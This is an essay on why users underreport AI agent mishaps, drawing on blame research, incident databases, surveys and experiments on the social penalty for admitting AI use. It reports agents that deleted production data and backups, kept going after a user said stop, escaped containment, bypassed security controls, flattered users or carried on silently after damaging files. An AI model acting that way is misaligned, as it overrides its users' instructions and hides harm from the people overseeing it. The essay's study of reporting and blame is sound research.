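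The evidence for this is mixed. Jerry Burger pooled 22 studies in 1981 and found strong support for Shaver's link between similarity and leniency. In *An Experimental Study of Defensive-Attribution Theory*, Moroi asked 153 undergraduates to assign responsibility for four traffic accidents. The main test did not support Shaver's hypothesis. Walster's hypothesis held for the people who caused the accidents but not for the victims.

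Crane's thread doesn't settle the matter either. Most of his critics on Hacker News presumably write software, as his company does, so on Shaver's account we might expect them to sympathise. Perhaps they saw him as a chief executive who had trusted AI too much, and therefore as unlike themselves. But if observers can decide afterwards who counts as similar, the theory will fit almost any thread. Commenters who described their own mishaps did get kinder replies, as Shaver would predict, but they had also lost much less.

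Cook and Woods's *Distancing Through Differencing* describes how people look for differences of this kind after an accident. Its case is a chemical fire during maintenance on a machine in the clean room of a large high-technology factory. Safety systems detected the fire, shut off the flow of chemicals and put it out automatically, which gave the company a chance to learn with little harm done. But the managers, safety officers and workers took a narrow view of what had happened. People who reviewed the event concentrated on how the place and people involved differed from their own circumstances, and some of those differences were imagined. The organisation was effective by almost any standard, so this habit isn't limited to badly run organisations.

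Distancing causes a loss that the decision rule leaves out. Someone reports a mishap and puts up with the ridicule, but readers decide that it could only happen to someone less competent and leave their own tokens and backups as they were. Some differences do matter. A developer on a Mac is right to think that a fault in how an agent handles Windows folder pointers won't affect them in the same form, but their own agent could still delete the wrong folder.

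Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, considers a gentler kind of laughter, over chatbot answers that recommended eating a small rock every day or miscounted the letters in a word. People who share such answers already know the truth. Sarkar argues that they enjoy imagining a naive user who would believe the answer, while keeping their distance from that naivety. Sarkar thinks the joke stays friendly as long as they can see something of themselves in the imagined user, and would otherwise become cruel mockery of people who can't tell truth from nonsense.

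When an agent deletes a database, readers don't have to imagine the user, because the user is a real person who may have signed the post. Sarkar doesn't discuss agents, so applying the argument to them is speculative, but it would help to explain how jokes about a machine become jokes about its user. Sarkar also observes that people who defend a model often end up accusing the user. For example, explaining that a chatbot can hardly count letters because it doesn't process them individually implies that the user was silly to ask. The commenter who wrote that Crane had given "non-deterministic software root access" did the same. The description of the software is accurate, and it makes the agent's behaviour seem like something only Crane could have prevented.

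When automation is involved, blame also tends to fall on the person nearest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator, who had only limited control over the technological system, absorbs the blame and so protects the system.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought too much water was flowing, so they shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. The control room did not directly show the water level in an important tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, and they were misled because that tank stayed full. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline.

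Elish expects this kind of blame to take shape soon after a well-publicised accident. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technician. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Stories about AI agent mishaps usually appear within days, so people judge the user before anyone outside the vendor has seen a log.

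Critics have a stronger case against an agent's user than against a reactor operator, because users often choose what their agent can access, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had no say in the design of the control room. Users have a good deal of control before a session starts and much less once it is running. Critics can therefore fairly blame Crane for having no recent backup elsewhere, but less so for the token's hidden permissions. They can fairly blame Yue for connecting her real inbox to an agent, but hardly for the agent continuing after she told it to stop.

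Elish also warns that people who blame themselves for an accident may not use their legal rights. The same belief could prevent a report even if strangers would respond kindly. A user who thinks "I should have had a backup" may never suspect a fault in the product, and so would not expect a report to lead to a fix. In the decision rule, pF is then zero, and with the earlier figures the user stays quiet once the chance of ridicule passes 10%.

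### The case for holding users responsible

None of these explanations shows that the critics are wrong about what users ought to do. The Daily WTF, a website about software disasters, published one of the more careful criticisms of Crane. Its writer went through the steps of creating a Railway token and found that even the narrowest kind could do anything within one environment. The writer also thought that deleting backups along with the data was a bad choice. But the writer thought PocketOS had failed too, by leaving a key where an agent could find it, not reading the documentation on backups, and apparently no longer making separate backups. According to Cursor's documentation, the tool asks a person to approve every action it takes through an outside service, unless the user has exempted that service.

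The writer insisted that a disaster is "never one person's fault" and that the article was not an invitation to laugh at Crane, but the article is often sarcastic about him. It advises readers to understand a tool before relying on it and to keep keys secret. That advice would have helped PocketOS whoever was most at fault, and readers can follow it without waiting for Railway or Anthropic to change anything.

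A programmer who wrote about the case on a personal blog complained that Crane's post lacked accountability, and described their own mistake from 2010. While releasing new software, the programmer had accidentally deleted the main copy of the company's code. The lead developer restored it, saw from the logs who was responsible, and told the programmer to write a script that would prevent the same mistake. The team had a safer process by the end of the day. This is a good argument for accountability, but nobody in the story ridiculed the programmer.

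Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software incidents, puts less weight on individual fault. In *Constraints and production pressure at eMudhra*, published on Surfing Complexity, Hochstein examines a company that issues the digital certificates browsers use to check websites. It needed cryptographic keys for sites in Europe and the United States, apparently before a deadline set by Google, but the secure devices for holding them were late, so its engineers created the keys in India and planned to move them later. When they rehearsed the transfer, a bug in their script cut a private key down to a single byte. Hochstein asks what constraints led them to the workaround, while granting that it is "tempting to fault the engineers". Several of these constraints were sensible security rules, including the requirement to use the devices that arrived late.

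On this view, calling the victim a fool stops people from learning from the failure, because they settle on an explanation before asking why the risky choice looked reasonable. In Crane's case, one would want to know why a token for managing web domains was in a file the agent could read, and why a small company thought its provider's backups were enough. The answer might be haste or ignorance, but it might also be a confusing screen that is misleading other customers in the same way.

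The claim is too strong as a description of Crane's thread, though. Technical comments outnumbered hostile ones in the sample of 50, and Railway fixed its API within the week, so people evidently learned a good deal despite the insults. The claim more plausibly describes readers who have already decided that only a fool could have such an accident, and people with later mishaps who see the scorn before deciding whether to post.

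Looking only at the constraints people faced can make almost any choice seem reasonable, but a developer who has no backup of their files still needs to hear that this is dangerous. Safety managers in other industries try to consider constraints while still holding people responsible, through a policy called just culture that spares honest mistakes but not recklessness.

### Whether mockery makes other users careful

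Critics could argue that even harsh mockery does some good if it frightens other people into making backups, but The Daily WTF's writer is pessimistic about this. He or she compares developers who lose data to agents with motorcyclists who speed without a helmet, who know the danger but have decided it doesn't apply to them. If that is right, the stories are poor warnings, and it is hard to see why insults would improve them. The comparison probably doesn't fit people like Baude, who only wanted some pages renumbered.

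A more basic problem with ridicule as an incentive is that it punishes disclosure rather than carelessness. Suppose a user without backups has a 5% chance of a mishap in a year and would expect 5 units of harm from ridicule if they posted about it. Ridicule adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 units to the expected yearly harm of having no backups if the user is certain to post, and nothing if they would keep quiet. Keeping quiet is also easier than making backups, and the user can still choose to do it after the mishap.

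That argument fails when the user can't hide the mishap. If a car-rental company's booking system goes down, its customers will complain and much of the story will come out whether or not the founder posts on X. Fear of public embarrassment might well make such a company more careful, and it would suppress little information. But someone who loses a folder on a home laptop, or catches an agent just before it deletes one, can keep quiet and nobody will know. Ridicule is therefore likely to suppress reports of small failures and near misses the most, and those reports could give the earliest warning.

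Mockery can also help a warning spread. Comic details such as the agent's frank admission surely helped the September story reach more people, and a dry account of folder pointers on Windows would have had fewer readers. But a joke may bring a large audience to one report while discouraging many others from writing theirs.

Published mishaps also make the next person who has one look worse. Crane listed other people's losses to show that the problem was widespread, but The Daily WTF's writer thought the list made Crane's choices "even more foolish", because the dangers were already well known. So q may rise as warnings accumulate. People who run into a known fault would then be the least willing to report it, and a vendor could mistake their silence for evidence that its fix had worked.

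Critics can avoid much of this by criticising the practice and leaving the person out. "Don't give an agent root access" gives the same useful advice as a joke about someone who did. The criticism need not be gentle, and it can mention that a user ignored a documented warning, since other users need to know that the warning exists. But the separation is clearer to the commenter than to the reader. Someone who has just lost a year of work and receives 19 sensible remarks about backups may feel mocked by all of them, and that feeling, rather than the commenters' intent, sets R the next time something goes wrong.

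## Surveys and incident databases: what goes unreported about AI

Anonymous surveys are a natural way to find people who kept quiet, but most surveys about AI at work ask whether people hide their use of it, which is different from hiding an error or not reporting a mishap. Such a survey would count an analyst who keeps quiet about using a chatbot that has never caused any trouble. It would miss a programmer whose whole team uses agents and who restores a wiped test database before anyone notices. It would also miss a hobbyist who tells friends about a lost folder but never thinks of writing to the vendor.

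### Hidden AI use and admitted mistakes

The broadest of these surveys is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, who answered online between November 2024 and January 2025. Each country's sample had at least 1,001 people and, with a few exceptions, matched the adult population by age, gender and region. The sample included 32,352 employees, and those who used AI at work answered questions beginning "At your work, how often have you…". The two best-known results are that 57% of these AI users had concealed their use of AI and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it.

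Both figures include people who answered "rarely". For mistakes, 25% chose "rarely" and 31% chose something more frequent. The 57% combines two questions that Fast Company Middle East reports separately. On those questions, 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI, and 55% had presented AI-generated content as their own. The 57% is presumably some kind of average, because the share who did at least one of these things must be 61% or more, and the share who did both can't exceed 55%. For hidden use, 61% is the better figure.

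None of those questions covered whether respondents told a manager about a mistake, so the two headline figures don't show how many mistakes stayed secret, or that most people hid theirs. Most of the mistakes were also different from agent mishaps. Respondents overwhelmingly used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and a typical error was probably an invented fact that someone pasted into a document, not a deleted folder.

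Surveyed employees were most likely to break the rules, for instance by uploading company data to a public AI tool, if their employer had banned generative AI (67%), compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. If an agent damages something at a company with a ban, the employee can't report it internally without admitting that they broke the ban. They would risk a sanction even if nobody ridiculed them online.

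Other surveys give lower figures for hidden use. Fortune (2025) reports that nearly a third of workers surveyed by the software company Ivanti kept their AI use secret from their employer. In July 2026 the AI platform Use.AI published a poll of 7,200 adults in the United States, Europe and Latin America. According to The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*, 46% would not disclose AI's role in work they presented as their own, although 54% thought other people should. The results differ at least partly because the surveys asked different questions. Ivanti measured secrecy from employers, Use.AI asked what people would do, and the Melbourne figure includes anyone who had ever avoided mentioning AI.

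Ivanti also asked why people hid their AI use. The most common reason, at 36%, was wanting a "secret advantage" over colleagues, while 30% feared losing their job. Someone who hides AI use to look brilliant may feel no stigma about it. Whatever their motive, people who hide their use can't tell their manager what an agent did wrong without revealing that they were using one. Hidden use therefore probably suppresses reports inside companies, but friendlier comment threads would bring few of those reports back.

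### Failures that users forget or don't notice

Even people with nothing to hide may not report a failure, because they have forgotten it or never saw it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) tested the memory of 73 experienced agent users, most of whom worked in software engineering or research. Each began by describing a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the paper studies, in which an agent carries out a task differently from how the user expected. The rest gave vaguer or more general accounts.

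The participants then read short scenarios based on real complaints and said whether the same thing had happened to them. The scenarios covered 23 categories of failure, from ignoring an instruction to running for hours without progress. The failures participants had recalled unprompted fell into 14 of these categories, but after reading the scenarios, they reported failures in all 23. The gap was largest for excessive flattery, which nobody had mentioned unprompted, although 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it.

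Forgetting flattery does little harm. It is more worrying that participants rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. Only 5 of 17 said an agent had ever bypassed a security control, and only 1 of 14 said one had exposed private information. Such failures may be rare, or users may not see them. With 14 to 17 people per category, the study can't give precise rates, but it shows that a failure can go unreported even when nobody is afraid of ridicule.

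Deleted files are probably easier to notice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In reports that made clear what the user knew, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately and 10% only later. But users who never notice damage would rarely report it, so the share of all such damage that is noticed immediately is almost certainly lower. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

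### Herb Sutter's anonymous poll

Herb Sutter, a programmer known for work on the C++ language, polled other people in the industry. In *Poll*, Sutter (2026) explained that people at many companies had been describing similar failures for months. These included agents escaping the environments meant to contain them, acting after being told not to, deleting production data, causing outages and writing very insecure code. Sutter linked to Crane's post about PocketOS, which was then circulating, as the latest example. Readers could vote anonymously on whether they had seen an agent do any harm or heard about it directly from someone who had.

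Voting in a poll, like reporting anonymously, exposes nobody to ridicule, but it can't get anyone's lost data back. People who wouldn't write a public post might well vote, but their votes wouldn't show whether the risk of ridicule or the effort of writing had put them off, because voting avoids both.

The poll is also a poor guide to how common these failures are. The voters were self-selected, and they voted after reading a list of alarming failures on the blog of someone who had already said he didn't trust agents with his passwords. The poll allowed second-hand accounts, so if an agent wiped a company's database and the person responsible told ten colleagues, one deletion could account for 11 votes. The poll would have been much more useful for studying underreporting if it had included a question about whether voters had reported the failure anywhere else.

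### How incidents reach the databases

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that every incident is based on one or more reports by third parties. When they wrote, editors had grouped more than 3,000 reports into over 750 incidents. By late September 2026, the highest incident number on the database's front page was 1697 and the highest report number was 7977. These numbers only roughly indicate the totals because the numbering can have gaps.

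The five incidents then at the top of the page came from four news outlets and a district attorney's press release. None involved an agent. One, which a local television station had reported in October 2022, was about a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader to follow his estranged wife. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) warns that entries can take weeks or months to appear, and this one took almost four years. The paper also argues that relying on news favours novel, emotional or deadly stories over technical failures in which nobody dies. Most agent mishaps are non-fatal technical failures.

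The OECD's monitor groups news reports into events and includes hazards, which are dangers that have not yet done harm. The AIAAIC Repository depends on people who enter incidents and controversies from public sources. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined both with the AI Incident Database, removed duplicates and dropped the OECD records that involved no actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and 6,129 came only from the OECD.

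The number of entries is also a poor measure of how many people a failure affected. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each covering one case, and 12 for 2025, which together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the 2025 cases came from three entries that described large groups of users. One of those entries was based on figures that OpenAI had published. A single statement by a company drawing on its own records can thus reveal far more cases than years of individual reports. A vendor would find it harder to produce such a figure for agent mishaps, because a log often doesn't show, for example, whether the user wanted files deleted.

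### Who discloses an incident first

A database entry that cites a news report may still have begun with the person harmed. One of the five entries from September 2026 concerns Rebecca Green, an Australian patient whose medical record contained a false claim, made up by an AI note-taker, that she used illegal drugs. Green told her story to the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster.

Hadan and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, tried to trace incidents back to the first person or organisation to make them public. They downloaded 622 AIAAIC reports from 2023 and 2024, selected those labelled as privacy or ethical issues, and added new ones each week until November 2024. After screening, 202 incidents remained. Two researchers read the reports independently, then met to settle their disagreements. They sorted the sources of disclosure into four groups:

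- victims and the general public, including witnesses
- outside investigators, such as journalists, police, regulators and researchers
- organisations that develop or use AI, or that hold large collections of data
- insiders and others who expose wrongdoing or security flaws, such as whistleblowers and friendly hackers

Victims and the public disclosed more incidents than any other group. In 14 cases, or 7%, the report did not identify a source.

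That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about failures from ordinary people, but the incidents were very different from agent mishaps. The most common type involved fake or non-consensual images, such as nude pictures of classmates that students made with AI. The victims may have had strong reasons to keep quiet, including shame, but they had not been harmed by trusting an AI system, so reporting did not mean admitting to a foolish decision. Green had agreed to the note-taker but had not chosen it or set it up. A developer who gave an agent access to the only copy of a project is in a more awkward position.

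*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from the same three collections. Every account came from a journalist, a regulator, a platform or someone involved in a lawsuit, and none included a child's own version.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with the documents that American securities law requires companies to publish, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, offers an explanation unrelated to ridicule, which is that a company's written record of harm could become evidence against it in court. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes, but don't call them incidents.

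### Agent mishaps on forums and bug trackers

Going public can get an agent mishap into the databases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists Crane's in its references as Incident 1469 in the AI Incident Database. But most of users' accounts of agent failures are probably in software discussions and bug reports instead.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 16,586 issues that users had filed on the code-sharing site GitHub about 13 AI coding projects, including Claude Code. The researchers removed setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs, and confirmed 547 safety failures. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. An AI classifier found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure of the kind they were studying. The true number is probably well above that, because the classifier missed about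 a third of the failures that human readers identified in a test sample.

| Collection | Main origin of the accounts | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database and AIAAIC | News and other public reports | 2,872 incidents involving any kind of AI |
| OECD monitor, as screened by Allmendinger and colleagues | News | 6,129 further incidents involving any kind of AI |
| Agent Incident Registry | Security advisories, research, press and other public disclosures | 92 failures without an attacker, among 487 records |
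| GitHub issues | Users of coding tools | 547 safety failures, among 16,586 issues |
| Reddit posts | Users of agents | 4,367 posts describing a failure, among 163,487 posts |

The rows count different things, so the differences between them don't measure how much each collection misses. Many of the Reddit complaints are about wasted time or money, and no incident database would accept them. Still, the hundreds of safety failures on GitHub and thousands of complaints on Reddit show that many users of agents do talk about failures, under usernames and to people who use the same software. Reporting a failure on GitHub may also be less embarrassing than posting about it on social media, since a bug report presents the event as a fault in the product.

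Reddit users seem more likely to post about serious problems. Mittal and colleagues found 163 descriptions of exposed information and only 89 of excessive flattery, although far more of their survey participants had experienced the flattery. Across all 23 categories, how often people posted about a failure was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it. The posts are therefore useful for identifying kinds of failure but not for estimating how common each one is.

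The forum data may also miss some effects of ridicule, because Mittal and colleagues removed deleted posts before their analysis. If someone posted about a mishap, read the replies and deleted the post in embarrassment, their account would be missing from the 4,367. The Agent Incident Registry has a similar rule. Kumar and colleagues had 487 records after merging duplicates, but they set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source. Nobody knows how many of these accounts people removed out of embarrassment. It may be very few, since posts disappear for many reasons.

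### Separating ridicule from other reasons for silence

None of these surveys or databases gives a reporting rate. The databases lack the total number of mishaps, and the surveys cover use, mistakes or experience but don't track whether people told anyone about a particular mishap.

Incident databases can't isolate the effect of ridicule. A user who fears mockery leaves the same gap as one who was too busy to write, didn't know where to report, or assumed that the vendor would do nothing. Less news coverage can also lower the count, even if users' behaviour doesn't change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that the AI Incident Database will miss a growing share of incidents because journalists will lose interest as AI becomes routine. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, but the paper suggests that this gain is much smaller than the loss from reduced coverage.

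Ridicule can distort trends as well as totals if it changes how often people report incidents. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a source can still show whether harm is rising or falling if it always misses roughly the same share of incidents. On Reddit, the share of complaints about agents that ignored instructions or departed from a plan fell from 31% to 21% in about 18 months. Mittal and colleagues plausibly suggest that models have become better at following instructions. But people may also have stopped posting because everyone had heard of the problem, or because they expected to be told that they should have known better.

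A survey could do better by borrowing the scenarios from *Babysitting AI Agents*. It would show people realistic failures and ask whether the same thing had happened to them in the past year, and whom they told about the most recent one. That would give a reporting rate for failures people noticed, with separate figures for colleagues, vendors and the public. People who told nobody could choose from a list of reasons, much as researchers have long asked hospital staff why they don't report errors. These answers would need caution, because someone who kept quiet out of embarrassment may find it easier to say they were busy.

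## Experiments on embarrassment, blame and admitting to AI use

Experiments randomly vary one condition and observe what people do, so they don't rely on people's own explanations for their silence. No known experiment has varied ridicule and then measured whether people report an AI failure. The closest ones study parts of the problem, such as what people lose by admitting they used AI, which anyone who reports an agent mishap has to do.

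### The price of admitting to AI use

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each of them. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell others which tool they had used. This result comes closest to measuring reporting, but the job was imagined and nothing in it had gone wrong.

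The second experiment tested whether that fear was justified. Another 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, from a human coworker or from nobody. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent, diligent and independent than the other two groups. The researchers varied the employee's age, gender and occupation across 384 descriptions, and none of these made a difference. Users seem to be right that some people will think less of them for using AI, though they may overestimate how likely strangers are to mock them.

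The penalty depended on who was judging and on the task. In the third experiment, 1,718 people chose between job candidates, knowing that their own pay would depend on how well the candidate performed. People who never used AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users were more likely to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the fourth experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails. Nearly everything an agent does is digital, so people who admit to using one may be judged less harshly than the first two experiments suggest.

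Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people to measure how disclosing AI use affects trust. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked its output.

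Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use. A person deciding whether to hide an agent's part in a mishap therefore has to weigh a certain loss of trust against a larger but uncertain one. Suppose admitting it lowers trust by 20 points and being found out lowers it by 30. Hiding it then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below 20/30, or two-thirds. An employee whose agent takes down a company server probably faces a higher risk than that, because the logs will record whose account it used. The stigma of using AI, like ridicule, should therefore suppress reports of small, private mishaps most.

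In a smaller 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a dismissal notice from the managing director to a coworker. Those who saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT gave him an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 among those who saw no mention of AI. The gap was a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). The loss of trust may be smaller for someone who let an agent tidy a folder, since few people would want a machine to write their dismissal letter.

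In 13 studies with 4,956 participants, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026, *The AI Penalty*) found that participants paid workers less if the workers had used AI. This held for both real payments to gig workers and hypothetical payments.

### Engineers judging engineers

Many users of agents write software, so the opinions of other engineers matter more here than those of the general public. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to review a piece of Python code. Everyone saw the same code, but the researchers varied whether its author was described as a man or a woman and as having used AI or not. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated that person's competence 9% lower. Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, gives the average ratings as 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it on an 11-point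 scale (d = −0.31). Ratings of the code did not change significantly. Reviewers might be harsher on somebody whose agent had destroyed the work.

Women lost 0.83 points for using AI (d = −0.42) and men lost 0.41 (d = −0.21). Çıtak's figures show a smaller penalty for men, whereas Gai went further in HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, saying that a male engineer who uses AI "doesn't get penalized for that". Men who did not use the company's AI tool judged most harshly, taking 1.79 points off women who did. Fortune (2026) reports a similar difference in a test of identical résumés. Reviewers who knew that the applicant had used AI were 22% more likely to question whether they could trust "Emily" than "James". If women also lose more by admitting to a mishap, vendors will hear less about mishaps that happen to women, and they won't be able to tell from the reports they receive that others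 are missing.

Some of the penalty could be a reasonable inference, since an engineer who wrote the code alone has demonstrated more ability than one who had help. That inference can't explain why women lost about twice as much as men for the same code. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, that the researchers seemed to assume that adopting AI was good, without considering that engineers might have legitimate reservations about it.

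The same researchers surveyed 919 engineers and asked how strongly they agreed that their manager would think less of their coding if the manager knew they used AI. The average answer was 1.96 out of 7 among women and 1.75 among men, so the typical engineer expected hardly any penalty, although the experiment had found one. Only 33% of those who expected a large penalty used the company's tool, compared with 61% of those who expected almost none. This is a correlation, and engineers who already disliked the tool may have avoided it and also assumed that their managers disliked it.

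Reviewers who used the AI tool themselves did not penalise other users, which suggests that the penalty should fade as more people use AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (November 2026) supports that with an experiment on reviewers who already used AI routinely. The disclosure appeared in the commit message, the note a programmer attaches to a change in the code. The researchers detected no penalty, and their confidence interval ruled out one as large as Acar and colleagues had found. The participants also said they felt confident telling managers and colleagues that they used AI. Reimann, however, told Ober that trust fell even among people who used AI often. The two results may be compatible, since programmers have had more time to get used to AI-written code than students have had to get used to AI grading.

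The penalty for admitting to AI use was still large outside programming in spring 2026, according to Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*. The company, which makes workplace software, showed 961 American office workers the same email from the same imaginary colleague, with or without a note that AI had helped to write it. Those who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. When the note said that AI had helped the team and the client, 51% recommended the colleague, compared with 43% when it was about saving time. The share was higher still when the email didn't mention AI. The judgment that AI users were lazy almost disappeared among people whose own teams celebrated AI. Atlassian didn't assign people to those teams, though, and workers who like AI may be more likely to join them.

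Atlassian also surveyed 1,006 office workers, and roughly three in four said they were open with their manager and peers about using AI. Evidence that people are penalized for disclosing AI use is therefore weak evidence that they stop disclosing it. They may not know about the penalty, as the engineers apparently didn't, or they may think honesty is worth it.

None of these experiments involved an AI mishap, so they measure the stigma of using AI, not the stigma of having it fail. The stigma of failure could grow as the stigma of use fades. Once everyone in an office runs agents, a person whose agent deletes something can no longer blame an unfamiliar technology, and colleagues whose own agents have worked properly may conclude that the user was at fault. This is a guess, but it is one reason not to assume that mishaps will become easier to report as AI use becomes normal.

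### What people give up to look independent

Most of this research records people's opinions or what they say they would do, but Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, observed people acting against their own interests. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort images into categories. The workers chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. The AI was right 85% of the time, more often than any worker was alone. A human resources specialist would review the workers' results, and the firm would invite 30% of them back at double the pay.

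Almog varied only whether the specialist could see how often workers had switched to the AI's answer, in addition to how accurate their final answers were. When switching was visible, workers switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They gave up correct answers to look less dependent on the AI, even though they knew that the firm had instructed the specialist to judge them on expected accuracy in the same AI-assisted task. The firm told some workers that the specialist already knew they had strong records, but this made no difference.

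Almog's explanation can be put as a rule. Let κ be the chance that the AI is right and p the worker's confidence in their own answer. With nobody watching, the worker does best to switch whenever p is below κ. If the worker expects a penalty for each switch that is worth λ in accuracy, they switch only when

p < κ − λ

Suppose κ is 85% and λ is 10 percentage points. A worker who is being watched and is 80% sure of their own answer keeps it, even though the AI's answer is more likely to be right. A worker who is 50% sure still switches. Being watched therefore changes only the decisions where the worker had little to gain by switching. If reporting works the same way, ridicule will first stop people who have little to gain from reporting, as the earlier comparison of founders and hobbyists also suggested.

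The workers' fears were also accurate. Almog rehired some of them to rate one another, and each rater's pay depended on the future accuracy of the person they were paired with. The raters marked down three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, so they judged others much as they had expected to be judged. The same may be true on forums, where some of the people who are afraid to post about a mishap have probably laughed at someone else's.

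### Blame when a person and a machine both err

The best-known experiments on this question concern cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020), participants read about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control of the car, one driving and the other able to step in. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

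In many of the publicised agent deletions, the agent issued the wrong command and the user had no proper backup, so both made mistakes. The result for cars suggests that readers of such a story will blame the agent too little. Awad and colleagues worried that the public would underreact to faults in automated cars for this reason. With agents, the same tendency could make the report less useful as a warning about the product and make the reporter regret writing it.

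But someone who reports an agent mishap might fare better than the driver in the experiment. The driver had killed a stranger, whereas the user of an agent usually suffers the loss themselves, and readers may feel sorry for them. An agent mishap also has more parties to blame, though that did little to spare Crane.

Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted a human who disclosed using AI even less than they trusted an AI agent doing the same task alone. They argue that this happens because it is unclear who is responsible for shared work. The code-review experiment found no sign of this among people who used AI every day, and its researchers suggest that the uncertainty matters mostly to people who are unsure what role AI should have in professional work. Kim and colleagues link the lower pay of AI users to how much agency, as well as effort, other people think they had. Together with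 the car experiments, this suggests that users get less of the credit when an agent succeeds and more of the blame when it fails. None of these researchers tested both effects on the same people.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When three students who knew nothing of the experiment sat together, at least one reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%). If each had been as likely to report it as a student alone, that figure would have been 98% (1 − 0.25³). Students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time.

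Embarrassment is the popular explanation for why people in a group may not react to smoke. Nobody wants to look frightened of what may be steam, so everyone stays calm and takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this explanation to artificial general intelligence, AI that could do roughly anything a person can. He argued that people who privately worried about it were waiting for something like a fire alarm, an event that would make it socially safe to act worried, and that no such event would come.

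Grace (2021), who also writes about the risks of AI, calls the underlying idea "fear shame" and recognises the feeling, but doubts that the experiment demonstrates it. Students who had stayed in the room said afterwards that they had decided the smoke was not from a fire, and claimed to have paid little attention to the others. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people responded less to an emergency when others knew of it, even though the others couldn't see how they responded. Grace also notes that wearing a cape in public feels similarly difficult, so people may be reluctant to stand out at all, rather than to look afraid in particular. The groups may even have judged correctly, and people on their own may be too easily alarmed.

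The silence has other explanations besides embarrassment. The essay *Bystander Apathy* puts diffusion of responsibility first, meaning that everyone hopes somebody else will take on the burden of acting. A user who runs into a common fault may likewise assume that the vendor has already heard about it. In the smoke experiment, some of the delay also came before students had noticed anything they might be embarrassed to report. According to the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, students who were alone noticed the smoke in about five seconds, while the first person in a group took more than 20. After four minutes, only 12% of the groups had reported it.

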